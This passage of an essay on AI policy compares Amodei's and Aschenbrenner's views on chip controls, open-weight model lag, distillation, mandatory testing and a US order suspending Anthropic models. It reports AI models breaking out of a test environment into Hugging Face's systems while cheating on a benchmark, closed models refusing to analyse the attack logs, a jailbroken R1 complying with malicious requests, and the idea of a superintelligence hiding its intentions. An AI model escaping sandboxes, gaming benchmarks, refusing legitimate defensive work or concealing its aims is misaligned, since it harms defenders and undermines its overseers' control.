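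Publication also helps everyone by letting labs adopt each other's improvements, a benefit LeCun did not emphasise. Amodei expected both American and Chinese labs to adopt any of DeepSeek's efficiency improvements that were new to them. If two labs both become three times as efficient, the one with twice as many chips still has twice the effective compute, so chips matter more as methods spread more freely.

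This was close to Amodei's reading. He argued that DeepSeek's real achievement was V3, not R1, and that even V3 was no more than the normal trend would predict. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance fell about fourfold a year, slightly faster than Aschenbrenner's rate. In line with that trend, V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, at a lower cost. He thought that R1 "essentially replicates" o1, and that several companies could do the same because this kind of reinforcement learning was new and raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million still brought huge gains.

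Amodei called this a temporary "crossover point". He expected few companies to keep up once spending on this stage reached hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. He argued that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips, and that only export controls could stop China from getting them. He did not think DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips showed that the controls had failed. Some were chips that Nvidia could still sell to China, some had probably arrived before a ban, and others looked smuggled. He said a buyer could hide $1 billion of purchases but would find it hard to hide $100 billion.

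Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so Amodei had a commercial interest in the chip controls. His argument still challenges Aschenbrenner, who also wanted to keep the United States ahead but thought American secrets were worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the compute, and the chip controls only three times. If competitors can find the important methods within months, Amodei's priorities are better. A supporter of Aschenbrenner can reply that V3 shows how far good engineering can make up for a shortage of chips, which is a reason to keep engineering methods secret.

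Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei expected the gap to widen.

### How far behind are open models?

The best open models have trailed the frontier by much less than the couple of years Aschenbrenner had in mind, although estimates of the lag differ.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, has made some of the most careful measurements. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

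1 / (1 + e^(-(θ - δ)))

CAISI puts the models on a single scale by finding the values that best fit all the results. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about level on that scale with OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months.

The two estimates differ because they rely on different tests. V4 scored 96% or 97% on three sets of competition mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5, the best American model tested. But on a private CAISI test of translating software between programming languages, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. Developers can prepare for public benchmarks, deliberately or not, so private tests are a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work.

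The next open model had a shorter lag of six months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about level with GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and promised to release its weights by the end of the month. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) said that the model trailed the strongest closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, but beat the others tested. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that early benchmarks and demonstrations might overstate the model's reliability in real work.

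K3 was much weaker at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing institutes, had it attack 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated company network, K3 got through an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack, against 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests.

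K3 may nonetheless matter more than R1 did. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, wrote that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas K3 and Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow fast. They also warned against using one fixed set of benchmarks to measure the lag over several years, since each benchmark reflects what models could do when it was designed.

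The newest estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), covers the longest period. For each major open model, it counts the days between the release of the first public closed model with an equal or better score on a combined index and the release of the open model's weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in July 2024. R1 was 130 days behind, K3 was 95, and its successor K3.1 Pro was 64 when its weights came out in November 2026. By 3 December that lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

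Two other estimates fall between Raschka's and CAISI's. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a lag of 4.4 months, using data from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, covers only cyber skills.

The table converts these lags into effective compute with Aschenbrenner's rate of half an order of magnitude a year.

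| Open model | Lag | Closed models' advantage | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, at release | 130 days | 1.5 times | Raschka |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | 2.2 times | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 1.8 times | CAISI |
| Kimi K3, at release | 95 days | 1.3 times | Raschka |
| Open models on long tasks | 4.4 months | 1.5 times | Mozilla |
| GLM-5.3, cyber skills only | 6–7 months | 1.8–2.0 times | Barry |
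| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | 1.3 times | Raschka |

None of these lags amounts to anything near the tenfold advantage of a two-year lead, and even the longest amounts to less than the factor of three that Aschenbrenner attributed to the chip controls. The gap also hasn't widened since 2024, at least among the models that anyone can use, although he and Amodei expected it to.

These conversions assume equal hardware, which Chinese labs do not have. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the major American companies had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek. On Aschenbrenner's trends, more computing power and better methods together raised effective compute tenfold a year, so a leading model has about 3.2 times as much as one six months behind. If the leader used two to three times as much hardware, that would explain most of the difference, leaving a factor of only 1.1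 to 1.6 for better methods.

However, a lab that uses distillation, which means training on a better model's answers, can match that model's scores without knowing how to build its successor. The lab's methods may therefore be further behind than its models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so much worse at hacking than its other results would imply.

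The measurements also leave out models that American labs have not released. If a lab finishes a model six months before releasing it, a public lag of six months means an actual lag of a year, and the advantage by Aschenbrenner's formula is 3.2 times instead of 1.8. A lab with an automated AI researcher, the model whose theft Aschenbrenner feared most, could use it for its own research long before selling access.

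## What do the two sides want governments to restrict?

Aschenbrenner wanted the US government to help labs guard their weights and methods. In 2026, officials and companies argued mostly about restricting other activities: using Chinese models, renting chips, copying models through their outputs, and releasing the most capable models.

### Limits on open models

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged American developers to release open models but left the choice to them. A year later, Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, and some officials wanted to discourage American companies from using it. They discussed limits on government purchases, security warnings and regulatory pressure, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises Axios's reporting. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese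 labs on its Entity List, so that Americans would need a licence to use their technology.

A ban on Chinese models could keep American companies from becoming dependent on them, but it would not protect any American secrets. It would also be very hard to enforce because anyone can download the model files, as Uko (2026) noted in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*.

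On 24 July 2026 Nvidia, Meta, Palantir and others signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter against such limits. By early August it had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, but argued that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that competition among many developers spreads the gains from AI. They asked the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

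Many of the signatories would profit from this. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run AI, as Shepard (2026) observed in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. DoorDash uses Kimi for some internal tasks, and SpaceX has bought the maker of Cursor, a coding tool that has a model built on Kimi. OpenAI and Google, which mainly sell access to closed models, signed a few days late. Their support is harder to attribute to self-interest, though signing didn't commit them to releasing their best models.

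Anthropic did not sign. David Sacks, who has advised the Trump White House on AI, accused it of trying to "kneecap open source", and the investor Bill Gurley thought it was protecting its business, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. Amodei replied in an Anthropic statement on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good.

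Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for repression or permanent military superiority. This danger is the same whether or not that government publishes its models. He wrote that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to China's army and security ministry. A ban that binds only legitimate American businesses would probably not stop criminals either.

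Aschenbrenner had the same main fear. He objected to giving China American technology, and that argument gives no reason to ban Chinese open models. When Moonshot publishes its weights, American labs can study them. This source of information may not last. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, published that October, Fedasiuk (2026) predicted that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable, though Moonshot still released the weights of K3.1 Pro in November.

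By then the administration was considering a milder measure that would require companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report of 20 November. One target would be Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb said it ran its few Chinese models only through American providers. It was unclear whether the plan had much support, and officials had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over its open models. Two House committee chairmen were also investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI. Dean Ball, a policy researcher now at OpenAI, had predicted that the administration would see that its best strategy was to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open models, as Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made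 the case for export controls* reported.

### Chip controls

Amodei would rather keep China from getting chips. In its May 2026 policy paper *2028*, Anthropic argued that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Aschenbrenner had hoped secrecy would secure a lead of about two years.

Anthropic's paper also addresses how many AI chips China can make, a question Aschenbrenner had left open. It cites an analysis that expected Huawei's chips to supply only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also cites another study's estimate that with stricter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Some of that advantage would exist without controls. But if these figures are roughly right, shortages hold Chinese labs back much more than the threefold difference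 in price that Aschenbrenner calculated.

Chinese companies had been able to avoid US export controls by renting American chips in other countries. On 15 November 2026, BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, announced a rule to prevent this (BIS, 2026). BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which surprised an expert quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

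The rule took effect on 19 November. Advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a company headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. They also need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

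If a Chinese lab loses access to rented chips, it may need longer to train each new model. The delay would matter even if each new model were as close to the frontier as K3, because a lab falls further behind between releases. A lab that starts three months behind and releases a model every six months is nine months behind just before its next release. If it releases one a year, it is 15 months behind. At Aschenbrenner's rate of algorithmic progress, the slower schedule would raise the American advantage just before a release from 2.4 times to 4.2 times.

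Chip controls don't affect chips already in China, and Amodei describes smuggling as rampant. They also can't stop people from running stolen or published models on hardware they already have. But the controls don't depend on keeping ideas secret, so advocates of open weights can support them. The July letter doesn't mention exports to China. Nvidia has an interest in selling there, while Anthropic benefits if its Chinese competitors have fewer chips.

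### Distillation

American accusations of distillation became much more specific in 2026. In April Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, accused China of stealing American labs' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". According to The Next Web, the White House then accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation.

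If Moonshot did copy Fable, as it is accused of doing, that would probably explain only part of K3's ability. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, withdrew it three days later and could not restore it until the end of the month. Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July, so if it had only public access, it had a few weeks at most to copy Fable. That is enough time to improve a model late in training, but probably not to produce most of its abilities. Moonshot could have spent longer copying older models.

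Anthropic said in October that people had sent its Claude models large volumes of requests to extract their reasoning and other capabilities. In response, it separated its models more strictly from one another and stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, since such edits had helped them extract reasoning. Zhou (2026) describes these changes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

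Amodei wants the government to act as well. He argues that distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese labs partly evade the chip controls. He thinks it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. If he is right, stopping distillation would leave Chinese labs further behind. It would not stop a lab from finding a method on its own, as DeepSeek probably did with R1.

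The signatories of the July letter defended distillation as a common way to improve and test models. They accepted that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" were a legitimate concern, but wanted the government to address them with targeted legal and commercial rules instead of sweeping restrictions. Amodei said he wanted targeted rules too, so the two sides disagree mainly about which kinds of distillation to restrict. Nobody objects when a company trains a small model on the answers of its own larger one. OpenAI objected when it thought DeepSeek had broken its terms of service by training on its models' answers, yet it signed the letter. The signatories didn't say how the government should treat a startup that breaks such terms on a small scale.

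According to Zhou, the federal government had no comprehensive policy on distillation as of October. By 20 November it had still not punished any Chinese company for distillation, despite a House investigation and Bessent's threat of sanctions.

### Mandatory testing

Amodei also wants to require developers to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from most startups and universities, would be exempt. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he is open to mandatory testing before release but that the "right version matters a lot", according to notes quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary system for labs and the government to cooperate on releases.

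Testing matters more for open models because a developer can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. Users can also retrain a model to remove its safeguards. Anthropic complained in its May paper that a version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a way of getting around safeguards), compared with 8% for American models. For an open model, that comparison matters less than what the model could do for someone who had removed its safeguards.

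American law can't require a Chinese lab to test a model before publishing it. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree to some of it because AI-designed biological weapons would threaten China too. Even then, testing before release wouldn't cover a model that a state keeps for itself.

What a government should do with the results depends on whether widely available models help defenders more than attackers. The letter's signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many independent teams will find and fix more flaws. An example soon followed in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported that commercial closed models refused to analyse the attack logs,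 so Hugging Face used open models that it ran itself. The Next Web identifies the model as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and says it reviewed more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions.

This is good evidence that strict safeguards can obstruct defenders. It doesn't show that publishing the best models helps defenders overall, because attackers would get them too. A lab can instead give selected defenders early access, as Anthropic did with its Mythos Preview model. Anthropic says Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But a lab has to choose those defenders before it knows who will need help.

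Amodei thinks attackers may benefit more than defenders, especially in biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Even in the best case, defending against it would take years, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines. Software developers can often release a fix within days, so arguments based on open-source software are weak evidence about biology. Amodei's example is only a prediction, though, and he wants tests to settle the question.

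Scott Alexander, who writes about AI risk, thinks governments should wait. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that the public resists precautions before a disaster and demands them afterwards, so he thinks campaigners should push for early action only when the first disaster would leave no chance to learn from it. He includes a takeover by superintelligent AI, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it could win. He excludes hacking because he expects a costly wave of attacks would lead governments to act long before the internet collapsed.

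Alexander's argument is harder to make for bioterrorism. He notes that the median non-state attack listed on Wikipedia killed no one, and that AI will make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so he expects a small attack to provoke a ban in time. But he concedes that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning, because attempts are rare and AI is improving fast.

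A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that attempts occur independently, *r* times a year on average, and that AI takes *t* years to go from doubling an attack's deadliness to multiplying it a thousandfold. The probability of no attempt during that time is

e^(-*rt*)

If the interval is one year and attempts average one a year, the probability of no warning is 37%. It falls to 2% with four attempts a year and rises to 78% with one every four years. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent, and thinks hacking alone would probably alarm governments enough. However, a ban would not remove models people had already downloaded, so waiting is a much safer policy for hacking than for biology.

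### State control of closed models

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to switch both models off for everyone to comply.

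The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* analysed it. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. Anthropic understood the technique to amount to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

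The legal basis was new. The Commerce Department relied on its power to control emerging technologies and on rules meant to keep exports from foreign military intelligence. But since 2009 it had repeatedly advised companies that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to require a licence on these grounds for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose. One of Anthropic's customers sued.

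On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. The government remained involved in releases. At its request, OpenAI had first released its next models only to a small group of partners. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that two people told CNBC in July that the administration was now deciding who got early access to frontier models. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases.

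Much of this resembles Aschenbrenner's forecast. He expected officials to become alarmed around 2026 or 2027, perhaps because AI could hack critical systems by itself. He thought the labs might remain private companies and work with the government as defence contractors do. But the June order restricted the customers of finished models. It did not protect weights or training methods from spies, and the labs have not merged or moved their researchers to a secure site. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a 2026 review of his predictions, found growing national-security involvement but no government AGI project. It left his forecast of such a project open because the deadline had not passed.

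The order also shows why his trust in the state's checks and balances worries his critics. The executive shut down a product with a single letter, on disputed legal authority and without publishing its evidence. About 100 cybersecurity leaders objected that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the next day and cited the order as proof that customers could not rely on American models. A government can't switch off an open model that customers run on their own computers, so those customers keep their access, but misuse is also harder to stop.

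The Next Web pointed out that Anthropic's complaint in June resembled the July letter's case for open weights, since both argued that restricting one model does little good when others have the same abilities. But Anthropic was asking to keep selling access to a model it could still monitor and withdraw, and a developer can do neither once it has published a model's weights.

Aschenbrenner now has a financial interest in the closed labs too. Fortune (2026) reports that his investment fund tried to sell $3.5 billion of its stake in Anthropic in July 2026, after heavy losses, but the deal fell through. He wrote *Situational Awareness* before he had this stake, and he appears to have made no public statement on open weights since.
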